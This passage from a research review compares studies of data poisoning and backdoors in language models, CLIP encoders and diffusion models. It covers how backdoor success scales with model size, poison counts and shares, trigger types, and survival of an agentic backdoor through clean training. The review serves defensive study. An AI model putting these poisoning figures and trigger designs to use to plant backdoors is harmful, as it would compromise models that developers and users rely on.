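When both models received the same amount of poison, the larger one shifted less in three of the four pairs of models. The differences are small, and each score is based on only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so this isn't evidence that larger models resist poison. It does suggest that when poison was a fixed share of the data, the shift grew with model size mostly because the larger models received more poison.

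### The same poisoned dataset on small and large models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples varied with model size. They trained each model for five passes over the data and measured how much its behaviour had changed.

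The table shows how much the score rose for each tenfold increase in parameters, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Rise per tenfold increase in size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | None | 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to one politician | None | 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.022 |
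| Insecure code | A particular year in the prompt | 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.129 |

Larger models changed more on average, but this trend was weakest for the only true backdoor of the three. For that backdoor, the trend had the same direction after every pass, but its p-value was never below 0.05. The reported p-values may also be too low, because a table caption describes standard errors that allow for similarity within each model family, and eight families is a small number for that method. The main text, however, describes grouping by model instead.

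One family, Google's Gemma 2, went against the trend, with larger versions changing less on the two datasets without a trigger. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the trend is significant on all three datasets after every pass but the first, where the backdoor result is marginal. But leaving out a family because of its results makes a trend look more reliable than it is, and Gemma 2 shows that size alone doesn't determine vulnerability.

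The scores are also higher when an answer is specific and convincing, or when insecure code is otherwise well written. As with image generators, a larger model could therefore score higher than a smaller one that learned the same behaviour equally well.

An earlier experiment avoids this problem by counting wrong classifications. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models classify negative texts as positive. Bowen and colleagues report that the error rate was about 40% at 770 million parameters and nearly 100% at 3 and 11 billion. The larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. In a second experiment, which aimed to make the models worse at other tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected. The three sizes come from one model family, so neither result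 is strong evidence about models in general.

General damage may depend on size in a more complicated way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, which roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{\alpha}$$

On a logarithmic plot, both the slope $\alpha$ and the intercept, which gives $C$, rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $\alpha$ makes the damage shrink faster as $\epsilon$ falls. Larger models could therefore be damaged more at high shares and less at the tiny shares typical of backdoors. Halder and colleagues deliberately used higher shares than most attack studies do, and they didn't measure backdoor success.

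### Whether the effect survives clean training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, according to both Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of backdoors from poisoned pretraining data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did poison pretraining. They trained three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then put each model through several stages of clean training. The backdoor makes a model that operates a computer issue one fixed command. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, with the range over three seeds in brackets:

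| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

For the ordinary trigger, the difference between the smallest and largest models is far greater than the variation between seeds. The rate at which models produced the command barely changed at any size after the first clean stage, so the larger models may have kept more of the backdoor during that stage or learned it better to begin with. It is unclear which, because before that stage the models seldom produced the command, as they hadn't yet learned the format of the task.

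The trend is also less regular when the number of poisoned documents is fixed and each model size trains on a different amount of text, as in Souly and colleagues' design. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the rates from smallest to largest model were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. These are single runs, and the 20.8% is higher than the rate in any of the three runs at that size with a larger poisoned share, so the seed matters a lot. With 250 poisoned documents, no model produced the command after clean training, which suggests that the number sufficient for gibberish isn't sufficient for every behaviour.

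Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, clean fine-tuning reduced the shift from 18.6 to 7.4 points in their smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest. The smallest model kept 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%.

The kind of poison may explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues changed the answers to ordinary questions. Clean training can easily affect those answers, but a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so the model has little chance to unlearn it. Most of Graf and colleagues' models were also smaller than the smallest model in the other experiment. Testing both kinds of poison in the same models would show which difference matters.

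### What carries over to image generators

The constant number of documents is the hardest result to apply to diffusion models. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, and each of Souly and colleagues' documents had 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, so the 250 documents gave the model about 160,000 poisoned predictions in one pass. A denoiser trains on a poisoned image at one random noise level at a time. When there is little noise, the image itself contains most of the information the denoiser needs, so the caption has little influence and the denoiser learns little about the trigger. It may need many passes to learn the trigger at all the noise levels where the caption matters.

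Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to learn, because the model only has to make its predictions nearly random, without memorising any particular document. Switching to German uses a skill the model already has. The nearest equivalent in an image generator is an attack that makes the prompt "dog" produce a cat, which the model can already draw. SilentBadDiffusion has to teach the model new visual details, so there is less reason to expect the same constant number of poisoned examples.

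In SilentBadDiffusion's dilution test, the share of poisoned images seemed to matter more than their number. The type of model is only one possible reason for the difference from the language-model results. SilentBadDiffusion's triggers are everyday phrases, which compete with clean captions, while the language-model triggers were rare. The attack also trained for 100 passes over the data, whereas Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one. Researchers could separate these causes by training a denoiser on a nonsense trigger with varying amounts of clean data, first for one pass and then, in a separate run, for many.

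Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned finished models for several passes on a small dataset of fixed size, which is closer to how people customise image generators. Their explanation that larger models learn from fewer examples could apply to denoisers too. They also suggest that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models, but that would be no reason to expect size to affect backdoors that insert a logo or swap an object.

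Larger diffusion models are not necessarily trained on more data. Souly and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, but DeepFloyd trained the three sizes of IF for similar numbers of steps. If a developer enlarges a denoiser without adding images, a fixed number of poisoned images remains the same share of the training data, and the attacker gains no advantage from the larger model.

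### Image-text encoders

Evidence from CLIP-type models bears more directly on diffusion models, because CLIP-type models learn from captioned images and supply the text encoders for many image generators. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. They also found an accidental backdoor in the Conceptual Captions dataset and in a popular model trained on it.

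How many examples an attacker must poison in a larger dataset depends on whether the backdoor needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. A share of 0.01% is 300 pairs in a dataset of 3 million, but 40,000 in the 400 million pairs used for the original CLIP. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) similarly notes that a tiny share of such a dataset is still a considerable number of examples for an attacker to produce. If a fixed number were enough, as it was for making language models output gibberish, the attacker would need only 300 pairs in the larger dataset too.

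Two of the main studies don't show whether model size matters, because both used the same image encoder design, ResNet-50. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained on datasets of 3 and 15 million image-caption pairs, and *CleanCLIP* (2023) used a dataset of 3 million. The trigger in *CleanCLIP* is also a pattern in the picture, whereas a text-to-image generator normally takes only the text encoder from CLIP. A backdoor that responds to pictures would reach the generator only if the poisoning had also changed how the text encoder represents captions.
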